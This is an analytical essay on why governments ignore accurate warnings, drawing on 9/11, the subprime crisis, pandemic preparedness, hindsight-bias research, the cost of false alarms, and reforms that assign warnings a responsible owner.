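Betts thought every popular remedy was either impractical, because leaders have too little time, or likely to create new problems. If analysts always describe the worst case, leaders learn to discount it. If an official's job is to argue against the majority, colleagues can ignore her objections because she would have objected anyway. Merging several agencies into one may end their disputes over who should act, but it also removes a second opinion. Any plan to give a warning a single owner has this last problem, because an owner who shares the prevailing assumption may reject a warning that another agency would have taken seriously.

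Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, describes a paradox in Betts's work: accurate signals are always available before a major failure, yet failures are inevitable. The paradox is less puzzling if people can recognise the accurate signals only afterwards, but that would also make it harder to blame leaders for missing them. A study of surprise attacks includes every leader who rejected a correct warning, but leaves out those who wisely rejected a wrong one.

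Researchers on conflict prevention usually credit Alexander George and Jane Holl with the term "warning-response gap". Their 1997 paper, *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy*, is about wars that outside governments might have prevented. They argued that leaders resist warnings that would force them into difficult choices, such as sending troops or abandoning an existing policy. More accurate forecasts would not necessarily help, since a leader may put off a decision precisely because the forecast is credible and the choice is unpleasant.

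American policy on al Qaeda, Osama bin Laden's terrorist organisation, fits this argument fairly well. In January 2001, Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, wrote to Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, that the government needed to decide at the highest level whether al Qaeda was "a first order threat". He was still asking for that decision on 4 September. He described one school of thought that treated the group as a nuisance that killed about twenty Americans every eighteen months to two years. If that view was right, existing policy might be adequate, but if the threat was much greater, the government would have to consider going to war.

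No one forced a decision, according to the 9/11 Commission. A National Intelligence Estimate, the intelligence agencies' formal joint assessment of a subject, might have forced one, because such estimates draw attention in Congress and often cause open disagreement. The agencies had last completed one on terrorism in 1997. It was six pages long and mentioned bin Laden in three sentences.

Leaders could therefore avoid the difficult choice without rejecting Clarke's view. President Bill Clinton and President George W. Bush told the 9/11 Commission that they had understood bin Laden was dangerous. The Commission doubted they had grasped how many people al Qaeda might kill, or how soon. But even Clarke, in his September note, imagined hundreds of deaths, not thousands, so some of the delay was probably due to real uncertainty. Either president could have ordered the assessment and settled the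 question, so the number of agencies does not explain why neither did.

### What successful warnings had in common

Dahl compared intelligence failures with successes to find out what distinguishes them. He paired Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later, and the 1998 bombings of the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania with a 1993 plot to bomb New York landmarks, which the FBI stopped. He also listed 227 unsuccessful plots and attacks against American targets between 1987 and 2012.

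Dahl concluded that a warning prevents an attack when it is specific enough to act on and the recipient is willing to listen. The National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor* recounts that before the Battle of Midway, American codebreakers had broken an important Japanese naval code and worked out that Japan planned to attack the base there. An intelligence officer then had to convince Admiral Chester Nimitz that he could trust the analysis, according to *Pearl Harbor and Midway* (2016). Nimitz was the right person to convince because he commanded the Pacific Fleet and could move it.

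Dahl disagrees with Wohlstetter. Burkett, a CIA historian, explains in the review *Constructing Cassandra* (2017) that in Dahl's view, American officers before Pearl Harbor had too few specific signals to pick out from the noise. If Wohlstetter was right, agencies need better ways to sort the information they already have, whereas Dahl would have them collect more precise information. In a policy brief for Harvard's Belfer Center, Dahl argued that reorganising the intelligence agencies would not prevent future disasters.

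Burkett objected that Dahl expects too much of intelligence agencies. If leaders reject a warning, Dahl tends to conclude that it was not clear or specific enough, so the agency gets the blame even when its information was correct. Dahl replied in his book that a surprise attack does just as much harm whether or not the analysts were right. That is true, but it does not help decide which part of the process to fix. Dahl's second condition, that officials be receptive, is also difficult to test. If the only evidence that an official was receptive is that he acted, receptiveness cannot explain why he acted.

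Dahl later applied the same two conditions to COVID-19. In *Warnings Unheeded, Again* (2020), he noted that the intelligence director's statement of January 2019 had warned of pandemics alongside cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction and environmental change, which gave leaders little reason to choose one over another. Specific information arrived late. American surveillance systems could not detect the small number of infections probably spreading by early February 2020. At President Donald Trump's first briefing on the virus, on 23 January, his intelligence briefer told him it did not appear very deadly.

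By 7 February, however, Trump was telling the journalist Bob Woodward that the virus spread through the air and was deadlier than a severe flu. Dahl took this as evidence that the president knew how serious the threat was and still chose not to act. Trump said in his defence that he had been presenting an optimistic face to the country. Dahl did not blame Trump alone, because many other countries and American states were also slow, and states make many of the most important public health decisions.

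Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto object to explanations that rely on leaders' lack of will. In *Warning about War* (2020), they treat a warning as an attempt to persuade. Its success depends partly on the kind of conflict, the political situation and the relationship between the person giving the warning and the one receiving it. An official may believe a colleague who has been right before and ignore the same warning from a campaign group.

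Trust might help explain why consumer advocates' stories of abusive lending had so little effect on the Federal Reserve. But it cannot be the whole explanation, since senior Fed officials also rejected their own staff's proposals.

### Who had to act in the summer of 2001

Reports of planned terrorist attacks rose sharply in the spring of 2001. *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, takes its title from a remark by George Tenet, the head of the CIA. Abroad, American forces in six countries went to their highest alert, the Fifth Fleet left port in Bahrain, the American embassy in Yemen closed, and about twenty countries took part in operations against suspected al Qaeda cells.

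At home, officials mostly held briefings. On 5 July, Clarke met representatives of the immigration service, the aviation regulator, the Coast Guard and other agencies. Attendees said they were told not to pass on the threat information, and took this to mean that they could brief their superiors but not alert their field offices. A White House official remembered asking them to do what they could within the secrecy rules. The immigration representative asked for a summary to share with her field offices but never received one.

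Four days later, 37 officials from 27 agencies and organisations were told to "exercise extreme vigilance", and their agencies had to decide for themselves whether they needed more security. On 19 July the acting director of the FBI told his field offices to have teams ready to collect evidence after an attack, but did not ask them to look for plots. The 9/11 Commission concluded that the domestic agencies "did not have direction, and did not have a plan to institute".

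The contrast suggests that ownership mattered. A military commander who hears that his base may be attacked can raise its alert level that day, while nobody at the July meetings had a comparable job for the United States as a whole. But officials may have done less at home mainly because they expected the attack abroad. Almost all the specific threats concerned attacks overseas, and on 2 July the FBI told police forces that it had no information indicating a credible threat of attack inside the country, though it could not rule one out.

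An earlier exercise gives clearer evidence of divided responsibility, because several agencies learned of a specific gap that none of them could close alone. In 1998 Clarke asked the Pentagon, the aviation regulator and the Secret Service what they would do if terrorists loaded a small jet with explosives in Atlanta and flew it towards Washington. Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters but would need the president to decide when the pilots could fire, and there was no mechanism for getting that decision. According to the 9/11 Commission, the exercise ended without resolving the problem.

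### Three warnings before the attacks

On 10 July 2001, an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote a memo suggesting that bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. He recommended that the FBI list the schools, contact them and seek visa information about foreign students. He sent the memo to FBI headquarters and to agents in New York. The managers named on it did not see it until after the attacks, and the New York office took no action.

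A prompt response would probably not have exposed the plot, since the agent was more worried about a bomb on an aircraft than about suicide pilots. But it might have made FBI officials more suspicious in August, when agents in Minnesota arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, an al Qaeda recruit who had been learning to fly large jets.

Another warning concerned Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi. In January 2000, the CIA tracked them to a gathering of al Qaeda members in Malaysia and learned that Mihdhar had an American visa. By March it knew that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. But it did not ask until late August 2001 for them to be put on the list used to stop suspected terrorists at the border, and by then both were in the United States. The 9/11 Commission found four occasions in 2001 when the CIA, the FBI or both could have renewed the search for them. The FBI's New York office eventually assigned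 the search to one inexperienced agent and gave him thirty days. On 11 September, Mihdhar and Hazmi helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon.

The third warning is the best known. Bush had asked several times that year whether any of the threats pointed to the United States, and the CIA answered in his daily intelligence briefing of 6 August, in an item titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". It was the 36th item that year on bin Laden or al Qaeda, and the first about a possible attack inside the country. The item mentioned suspicious activity "consistent with preparations for hijackings" and an anonymous call about a group planning attacks with explosives. Much of the rest concerned events of 1997 to 1999. The item included no date or target for an attack and no request for the president to act.

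The briefing also said that the FBI was conducting about 70 full investigations related to bin Laden. Bush told the 9/11 Commission that he had found this heartening. A reader could reasonably have concluded that another agency was already dealing with the danger, and a warning can reassure its recipient in this way. The version that went to a wider group of officials the next day left out the investigations and the mention of hijackings. Neither the National Security Council nor Clarke's counterterrorism group met to discuss the threat described in the briefing.

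| | Phoenix memo | Mihdhar and Hazmi | August briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named recipient | FBI managers, who did not see it in time | Nobody for the whole case | The president |
| Power to act | FBI headquarters could contact the schools | The CIA could have them added to the border list, and the FBI could search for them | The president could direct every agency involved |
| Deadline for an answer | None | Thirty days for the FBI search, which ran past 11 September | None |
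| Outside check before the attacks | None | None | None |

The 9/11 Commission found that in each of the missed opportunities it examined, "no one was firmly in charge of managing the case". It wanted someone who could draw on intelligence from anywhere in the government and assign responsibilities to different agencies.

The finding fits the case of Mihdhar and Hazmi best. The CIA watched suspects abroad and the FBI looked for them in the United States, so tracking the two men as they moved between countries required both agencies. Dahl's objection that the warnings of 2001 were too vague is also weakest here, because the CIA had the names of two of the hijackers. Divided responsibility explains why nobody followed the whole case, but it does much less to explain why the CIA delayed having both men added to the border list, which it could have done without the FBI's help.

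The Phoenix memo mostly stalled inside one organisation, the FBI. The August briefing reached the president, the one person who could have overcome the divisions between agencies. But he had no formal duty to respond to it, and it was one article in a daily briefing that typically had six to eight. That case is better described as a warning without an owner who had a duty to answer it than as a case of divided responsibility.

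### The National Intelligence Officer for Warning

In the late 1970s the American intelligence agencies tried to give warning an owner by creating the post of National Intelligence Officer for Warning. This senior official was to watch for signs of a surprise anywhere in the world and alert the country's leaders. Most analysts specialise in a region or a subject, so each may notice only part of a danger, and an analyst who has spent years explaining why a country is stable may be slow to say that it no longer is. The warning officer was supposed to be free of both limitations.

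The post had little influence over warnings of terrorism. After the 1991 Gulf War, officials worried that they had received too little warning, and a study for Robert Gates, then the head of the CIA, recommended strengthening the officer's role. Witnesses told the 9/11 Commission that the recommendations made little progress under his successors. Responsibility for warning of terrorist attacks passed to the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, while a separate board had the job of issuing threat advisories.

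The Center had 30 to 40 analysts, who spent most of their time on questions about collecting intelligence. They did not analyse how terrorists might use an aircraft as a weapon or list the signs that someone was preparing to do so. Tenet recognised in late 2000 that there was too little analysis of al Qaeda's broader strategy. The Center set up a new branch for that work in July 2001, and the branch's head started on 10 September.

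The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which has overseen the intelligence agencies since 2005, abolished the warning post in 2011. A common argument against a separate warning officer is that every analyst should look out for danger. That makes sense if analysts know their own subjects best, but it can leave nobody responsible for a danger that falls between two subjects. In 2020, Dahl called for the post's return and a more prominent role for the government's medical intelligence centre.

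Restoring the warning officer's post would give someone the job of noticing a danger and telling the president about it. The officer would not be able to send up fighters, search for a suspect or order masks, and the officials who could do those things would not have to reply. In August 2001, a stronger warning officer could have demanded a new estimate on al Qaeda and perhaps forced the debate Clarke wanted. Beyond that, the officer could only have sent another warning to a president who had already received 36 briefing items about bin Laden or al Qaeda that year.

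## Hindsight and the cost of false alarms

Officials receive some warnings of harms that never happen, and responding to any warning takes money and attention. Whether it was unreasonable not to act depends on how likely the harm seemed at the time and how much money and attention it would have taken to guard against it. Both are hard to judge fairly after the harm has happened. In hindsight, a president who received 36 briefing items about bin Laden or al Qaeda before the attacks of 2001 looks careless, and so do bank regulators who heard about abusive subprime loans in 2000.

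### How knowing the outcome changes people's judgment

People who know an outcome tend to think it was more foreseeable than it was, which is called hindsight bias. Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor strongly influenced the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's doctoral research on the subject. In *Hindsight bias*, he credits her with showing how the bias led people to blame the Navy commander for missing signals hidden by noise.

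For *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975), Fischhoff had students in Israel read short passages about unfamiliar events. One passage described a war that began in 1814 between British forces in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He randomly assigned its readers to five groups. One group did not learn how the war ended. Each of the other four read a final sentence that stated a different possible outcome as fact, so three groups got a false ending. Everyone then estimated how likely each of the four outcomes had been, given the facts in the passage.

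| Outcome | Average estimate by readers who did not know the ending | Average estimate by readers who believed this outcome had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, using four events. In all 24 comparisons, people gave an outcome a higher probability if they believed it had happened. The increase averaged 10.8 percentage points and ranged from 3.6 to 23.4. It was proportionally largest for the outcomes that had seemed least likely, which matters for crises because they are rare.

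The ending also changed which facts seemed important. One fact was that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Readers who thought the British had won rated its importance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 among those who thought the Gurkhas had won. Likewise, an investigator who knows about a disaster may find a memo far more striking than its first reader could have.

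People who know an outcome have trouble ignoring it. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students who knew an outcome to answer as if they didn't, and their estimates were still 9.2 points higher on average than those of students who didn't know. In a third, students guessed how people who hadn't learned the outcome would have answered, and those who knew it guessed 8.7 points higher than those who didn't. Anyone who judges a past official faces much the same task as the students in the third experiment.

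Later researchers mostly found that hindsight bias is real but modest. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and estimated an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) had found a correlation of 0.17 across 122 studies, or about 0.35 on the same scale.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's own experiments have had mixed results. A catalogue of replications, FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one success, with 890 participants and an effect size of 0.60, and two failures. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda et al., 2025), found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians and a pooled effect size of only 0.12 across all comparisons. The other may come from the same project, since its summary reports the result in almost identical words.

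In a slow crisis, misremembering the timing may matter more than a shift of ten points. Fessel, Epstude and Roese (2009) asked people to repeatedly estimate the likelihood of an outcome as a sequence of events unfolded, and later to recall those estimates. People remembered fairly well how their confidence had risen, but thought it had risen earlier than it had. The sequences lasted less than a minute. If the same thing happens over years, an official who began to worry about house prices in 2006 might sincerely remember worrying in 2005, and her critics might think she should have been worried by then.

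The bias is hard to reduce. Warning people about it has no discernible effect, according to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's look back at the field. Asking people to explain how things could have turned out differently seems more promising. Arkes and colleagues found in 1988 that physicians showed less bias after giving a reason for each of several competing diagnoses, though some bias remained. But Guilbault and colleagues found that, overall, the bias was no smaller in studies that had tried to reduce it.

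### When a warning is worth acting on

A simple rule shows how likely a harm must be before an official should act. Let p be the probability of the harm, L the loss that acting would avert if the harm came, and C the cost of acting. She should act when

p × L > C

Suppose there is a 2% chance of a crisis each year. An alarm sounds in 80% of the years that have a crisis and in 10% of the quiet ones. A thousand years would look like this on average:

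| | Crisis years | Quiet years | All years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Alarm stays silent | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

A crisis comes in only 16 of the 114 years in which the alarm sounds (14%), so about six alarms in seven are false. Acting on an alarm is still right whenever the loss it would avert in a crisis is more than about seven times the cost of acting.

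If each response costs $1 billion and averts $20 billion of losses when there is a crisis, responding to every alarm costs $114 billion over the thousand years and averts $320 billion. If a response averts only $5 billion per crisis, the total falls to $80 billion, and the official should ignore the alarm even though it is no less accurate.

The alarm is still valuable because it lowers the benefit needed to justify a precaution. An official who knows only that crises come in 2% of years should take a precaution only if it would avert losses of at least fifty times its cost in a crisis. After the alarm sounds, the averted losses need to be only seven times the cost.

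In the rule, L is only the part of a disaster's cost that the precaution would prevent, though it is easy to use the whole cost by mistake. If a crisis would cost $100 billion and the precaution would prevent only a tenth of that, L is $10 billion. Betts noticed in his study of surprise attacks that false alarms harm later warnings, and the cost of acting should include that harm.

An official can also choose a smaller response. The yellow light in the lobby easily justifies sending someone to look at one smoke detector, even if it might not justify replacing every detector in the building. Reading and answering a warning takes so little effort that even a weak one can be worth a reply.

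### What economists and bankers expected of house prices

A regulator in 2005 would have found economists divided over whether house prices would fall. *Reasonable People Did Disagree* (2010), by Gerardi, Foote and Willen, reviews what economists wrote during the boom. All three worked at Federal Reserve banks, which gave them some reason to sympathise with officials who missed the crash, but readers can check the papers they discuss.

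Pessimists about house prices had a good argument. Dean Baker pointed out in 2002 that house prices had risen by almost 30% after inflation since 1995, while rents had risen by about 10%. But prices kept rising for about four more years, and early pessimists lost credibility. In 2005 Paul Krugman argued that bubbles were most likely in coastal areas where it was hard to build. Prices did crash, but some of the most bubble-like markets were in Phoenix and Las Vegas, which had plenty of land.

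The optimists included serious researchers as well as estate agents' representatives. In 2006, Smith and Smith compared owned houses with similar rented ones in ten areas and judged only one, San Mateo County, California, to be significantly overpriced.

Most economists who studied the question did not commit to an answer. Davis, Lehnert and Martin found that a house's annual rent, which had usually been 5% to 5.5% of its price, was 3.5% by the end of 2006. They calculated that prices might fall by 3% a year if the ratio returned to 5% by mid-2012. That would have been a total fall of about 15%, but prices fell by about 30% in three years.

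Gerardi, Foote and Willen concluded that the optimistic forecasts were wrong but not unreasonable when people made them. They relied partly on standard theory, which holds that if houses were obviously too expensive, investors could make huge profits by betting against them, and the bets would bring prices down at once. John Paulson and Paolo Pellegrini made such a bet in 2006, reasoning that prices would have to drop by almost 40% to return to their old trend. Gerardi, Foote and Willen thought this reasoning would have scored zero in an undergraduate finance exam, but the bet made the two investors a fortune. They may have been lucky, but a regulator could have done the same arithmetic and at least asked what a 40% fall would do to the banks.

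Analysts at the banks had estimated the losses that a fall in house prices would cause. *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (Foote, Gerardi and Willen, 2012) describes a 2005 Lehman Brothers report on likely losses from subprime loans. As quoted in *Conditional Insight, Unconditional Disaster*, the report predicted losses of 1% to 6% if house prices kept rising at a reasonable pace, 11.1% if they stopped rising, and 17.1% in a "meltdown" where they fell by 5% a year. Prices actually fell about twice as fast as in the meltdown scenario. *Making sense of the subprime crisis* (Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues, 2009) found the same pattern more widely. Analysts understood that a fall in prices would be disastrous, but gave it a low probability.

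The people who packaged mortgages into securities seem to have believed the optimistic forecasts. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), Cheng, Raina and Xiong traced the home purchases of mid-level managers in the securitisation business. If these managers had expected a crash, they should have sold houses or put off buying. On average they did neither, and some groups bought aggressively during the boom. This is better evidence than anything they said afterwards, because they were risking their own money. But it does not show what senior executives believed, and people who are paid to sell mortgages may talk themselves into optimism.

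Löffler (2009), a finance professor, was less forgiving. He argued that traditional risk models were not to blame for the surprise. Risk managers had apparently failed to use them, or senior managers had overruled the results. House prices in Massachusetts had fallen by more than 20% between 1988 and 1992, so there was also a recent precedent.

Regulators with good reason to think a crash unlikely would still not have been justified in ignoring the risk. Even at a 5% chance, a precaution would have been worthwhile if it could avert crash losses of more than twenty times its cost. Gerardi, Foote and Willen took a similar view. They doubted that any plausible model could have predicted a 30% fall, but thought a sound financial firm must be able to survive one. Their defence of the forecasters therefore does little to excuse regulators who let firms borrow more than thirty dollars for each dollar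 of their own. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* made a similar objection to the 2012 paper, that other investors' mistakes do "not absolve mortgage regulators from blame".

### Abusive loans needed no price forecast

A forged signature harms a borrower whether house prices rise or fall. The federal task force of 2000 had already reported such abuses, so an official could know without a forecast that lenders were cheating some borrowers. Anyone could also see that the payment on a typical 2/28 loan would jump after two years.

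House prices affected how much damage the loans did, because rising prices kept defaults low. It was also reasonable in 2000 to ask how common the abuses were, since subprime loans were a small part of the market and much of the evidence was anecdotal.

A false alarm in this case would be a borrower who could have repaid but was refused a loan. Suppose a rule on checking income would stop 100 loans, of which 20 would have ended in foreclosure. The other 80 borrowers would lose the chance to buy or refinance. The rule is worth having if a foreclosure does more than four times as much harm as a refusal. Greenspan's wish to keep credit available was therefore relevant, but it called for estimates of these numbers, which a forecast of national house prices would not have supplied. A ban on forging signatures would not have harmed honest borrowers.

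The same distinction applies to pandemics. The officials who ran the Crimson Contagion exercise in 2019 could find faults in the plans without knowing when the next pandemic would come. Deciding how much to spend on large stocks of masks or vaccines required some estimate of the odds. But agencies could cheaply settle who was in charge of what, and that was worth doing even if a pandemic was decades away.

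### The influenza programmes of 1976 and 2009

In early 1976, a new influenza virus infected about 230 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one of them. The virus resembled the one that scientists then linked to the 1918 pandemic, which had killed about 675,000 Americans. David Sencer, the head of the CDC, recommended vaccinating the whole country. In March, President Gerald Ford announced the programme and asked Congress for $135 million.

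Vaccinations began on 1 October. The government suspended them on 16 December, after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disease in which the immune system attacks the nerves. By then more than 40 million people had been vaccinated against a pandemic that never came. Later research found about one extra case of the syndrome for every 100,000 people vaccinated.

The programme could still have been a reasonable bet. Suppose the chance of a pandemic was only 2%, that it would have killed 500,000 Americans, and that vaccination would have halved the deaths. The programme would then have saved 5,000 lives on average, at about $27,000 each. These numbers are illustrative and leave out the side effects, but they show why an official might have gone ahead even if they thought a pandemic was unlikely.

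Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, whom the next health secretary asked to review the episode, argued more specifically in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978) that officials had treated making the vaccine and giving it to people as one decision when they could have decided separately. Making the vaccine in the spring kept open the option of using it. By October nobody had found the virus spreading elsewhere, so the probability of a pandemic had fallen, and the government could have stored the vaccine and watched for new cases. Waiting was also risky, because vaccinating millions of people takes weeks and influenza might have spread faster than the doses.

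A new H1N1 virus appeared in the spring of 2009, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic in June. The disease was milder than many people had feared, and governments did not use large amounts of the vaccine they had ordered. In 2010 the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly accused health authorities of wasting public money and causing unjustified fear. The *BMJ*, a medical journal, questioned some WHO advisers' ties to drug companies. In 2011 a review committee that Fineberg chaired criticised parts of the WHO's response but found no evidence of wrongdoing.

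The 2009 flu pandemic was probably not a false alarm. Laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths, but Dawood and colleagues estimated in 2012 that the virus had killed roughly 150,000 to 575,000 people in its first year. Officials had been right that a pandemic was coming, but many had overestimated its severity. American officials faced complaints about a vaccine shortage in October 2009 and about a surplus by early 2010.

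### Blame for a miss and for a false alarm

The public should want an official to weigh the loss averted against the cost of acting. The official may be weighing something else, the blame she would get for each kind of mistake. If M is the blame for missing a disaster and F the blame for a false alarm, she protects herself by acting only when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

With the 14% chance of a crisis after the alarm in the earlier example, M would have to be more than about six times F. A missed disaster may not bring that much more blame, because many people usually share responsibility for it and each can say that nobody could have known. A false alarm can often be traced to one person. Sencer lost his job in early 1977, although a new administration had also just taken office.

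The long gaps between alarms make this worse. In the same example, an alarm sounds about once every nine years, and a correct one about once every sixty. An official who hears one alarm in eight years of service will probably be remembered for wasting money if she responds to it, and her decision will probably be forgotten if she ignores it.

A precaution that works can look like a response to a false alarm, because the disaster doesn't happen and the public sees only the expense. If the Fed had banned unaffordable mortgages in 2001 and house prices had then levelled off, lenders could have pointed to the calm market as proof that the rule was unnecessary.

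Experts sometimes face severe blame for missing a disaster. In 2009 an earthquake killed about 300 people in L'Aquila, Italy, days after experts had met to assess the risk. Bernstein and colleagues (2016) recount in *Looking Backward and Forward* that in 2012 a court sentenced the group to six years in prison for manslaughter. They suspect the court assumed the experts had known what people learned only afterwards. The case was also about public reassurances before the earthquake, which can be wrong even if nobody can predict an earthquake. An appeal court cleared the scientists in 2014. Penalties like this could push experts to warn about everything, which would give the public more false alarms and less reason to listen.

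### Judging officials by what they knew

A fairer test is whether a competent official, knowing only what was available on a particular date, would have thought a precaution worth its cost. Since people can't reliably ignore an outcome they know, investigators should use records made before it. They should gather everything the official had received by that date, including reassuring reports and warnings about other dangers. They should also examine warnings that came to nothing, because a regulator who dismissed a correct warning has done much worse if it was one of only two warnings than if it came with fifty similar ones that were wrong.

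The response to a warning matters as much as the forecast. For the Fed in 2001, investigators would ask what its officials knew about abusive loans and how many good loans they thought the staff's proposal would stop. For the swine flu programme, they would judge the March decision to make vaccine separately from the October decision to start using it, since an official could pass the test on one and fail it on the other.

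Often the records contain no reasons, so people judge the decision by what happened afterwards. A duty to answer would therefore help the official too. She would have to write down how likely she thinks the harm is, what a precaution would cost and why she is declining it, and that record would give her a defence if she made a reasonable decision and was unlucky.

Officials might respond by writing cautious, noncommittal replies. Requiring a numerical probability makes that harder, because others can compare an official's estimates with what happens. If the estimates are accurate, about one in ten of the harms given a 10% chance should occur. For disasters that come once in fifty years, no single official will make enough estimates to check, so investigators would have to combine many officials' records or judge the reasoning itself.

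## What happened when a warning had an owner

Several governments have introduced some form of ownership, in one of three ways. The first is to make a single body responsible for a danger, though that body can still ignore a warning. The second is to require the recipient of a recommendation to reply by a deadline; the recipient can decline to act but has to say so. The third, meant to remove officials' discretion, is a law that obliges them to step in once a measurement crosses a set threshold.

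Governments hold inquiries after disasters, so far more is on record about owners who failed than about owners who dealt with a problem in time. These cases can show how each arrangement fails, but not how often it works.

### Northern Rock and a single regulator

In Britain, unlike in America, a single regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), supervised every bank. One of them, Northern Rock, had grown into the country's fifth-largest mortgage lender. Scoop's *UK Financial Services Authority Admits Failings Re Northern*, the text of an American embassy cable, describes how the bank paid for this growth with short-term loans from other banks rather than customers' deposits. When banks stopped lending to one another in August 2007, Northern Rock had to ask the Bank of England for help. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the government nationalised the bank in February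 2008.

About eighteen months before the rescue, an FSA panel reviewed Northern Rock's risks. It put the bank under the lightest form of supervision and lengthened the gap between major reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008). On that timetable, the next major review would have come about a year after the nationalisation.

Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, had his internal auditors examine the supervision of Northern Rock from January 2005 to August 2007. *The blame game* (Moore, 2008) reports the four failings they found. The supervisors had not pressed the bank's managers about how changing markets could hurt its business, and FSA managers had not properly checked the supervisors' work. The FSA had also assigned too few people to the bank and had not made full use of the information it already held about risks.

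The FSA was a named recipient and could act without anyone's consent. But no rule required it to answer a concern about a bank by a set date, and nobody outside looked closely at its supervision of Northern Rock until after the run. The case therefore tests only half of what an owner needs, which is to be a single body with the power to act.

Better supervision might not have saved the bank. Few people expected lending between banks to dry up everywhere at once, and a diligent supervisor could have judged that too unlikely to justify making the bank change its business. Sants admitted that the supervision had been unacceptable but said it was "impossible to judge" whether that had affected the outcome (Langton, 2008, *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse*).

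The FSA may also have failed to act because it held that a bank's directors were primarily responsible for keeping the bank sound. Its board reaffirmed this after the audit, according to Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision*. In a later report on the Royal Bank of Scotland, another bank that failed in the crisis, the FSA acknowledged flaws in how it had supervised banks in general, although the embassy cable had relayed the view that the failings were not systemic. Because the FSA was the country's only supervisor, those flaws affected every bank, and there was no second agency to take a different view.

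The Treasury, the Bank of England and the FSA, however, shared responsibility for handling a bank that was already failing. In 2004 they identified gaps in their ability to do so. *The nationalisation of Northern Rock*, a report by Britain's National Audit Office, explains that they did some work on the gaps but did not treat them as a priority. Since one body neglected the weak bank and three neglected the rescue plans, it is hard to blame either failure on the number of bodies responsible. Banks had seemed safe for years, which gave all three a reason to put the work off.

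### A lead department without enough power

The British government gives each kind of emergency a lead department. The Department of Health and Social Care was the lead for pandemics in England, so the risk had a named owner long before COVID-19 appeared.

The public inquiry into the pandemic concluded in its first report that this arrangement should end. NHS Providers' *UK Covid-19 public inquiry module 1 report* (2024) summarises the inquiry's finding that a single department had limited ability to coordinate and direct policy across government. A severe pandemic affects schools, borders, prisons and the economy, which the health department does not control. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reported that Michael Gove, a former Cabinet Office minister, told the inquiry that "too much was asked of DHSC" in the early days.

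The department met the first test of an owner, being a named recipient, but only partly met the second, having the power to act. The planning was also a problem. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1* (2024) deals at length with flaws in the government's risk assessments and with its main pandemic strategy, which dated from 2011 and was designed for influenza. Even if the health department could have given orders to every other department, it might only have carried out the wrong plan more thoroughly.

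The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that the Cabinet Office, which coordinates other departments, lead on emergencies that affect the whole of society. The Cabinet Office would monitor how well the departments had prepared, help them correct problems, and take unresolved ones to a committee of ministers. This would create an owner with wider reach that could also check on the departments.

Ministers declined to abolish the old model. They agreed that the Cabinet Office should do more, but "in addition to" the lead department, according to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*. The case for this is reasonable, since the health department has most of the relevant expertise, but two bodies in charge may each leave a problem to the other. The UK government has since said it has made significant changes to its crisis structures,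 though only another emergency on the scale of COVID-19 would properly test them.

### The Year 2000 computer problem

Many computer programs stored the year as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 they might treat the date as 1900 and make errors or stop working. In November 1997 Senator Robert Bennett wrote to President Clinton that the country lacked leadership on the problem and suggested appointing a "czar". Three months later, as a U.S. Senate committee recorded, Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion. Its chair, John Koskinen, told reporters that he had spent three years as a senior official at the White House budget office (White House, *Press Briefing by John Koskinen*, 1998).

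Some people doubted that the council could do the job. Yardeni (1998), an economist who feared that computer failures would cause a recession, called it too weak in *Year 2000 Recession?* the month after its creation. Koskinen could not repair the computers himself, because federal agencies had to fix their own systems and most of the country's computers belonged to businesses, states and households. He relied on the president's backing and on partnerships with industry and the states.

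In other respects the problem had an unusually clear owner. Everyone knew who was coordinating the government's work. Agencies reported their progress periodically, and both houses of Congress monitored the work. The deadline was a calendar date, so no official could extend it.

Very little went wrong. Federal officials called the result "a major managerial accomplishment" worth the billions of dollars it had cost, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Declares Y2K Rollover a Success* (2000). The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem subtitled its *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) "Crisis Averted". But officials who had spent or approved the money had a strong reason to prefer this explanation to that of an expensive false alarm.

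Sceptics pointed out that many countries had done far less repair work and also had few failures. In USINFO's *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), Koskinen maintained that there were few failures because the repairs had succeeded, not because the problem had been minor. A quiet New Year's Day is consistent with both views, so it can't show which is right.

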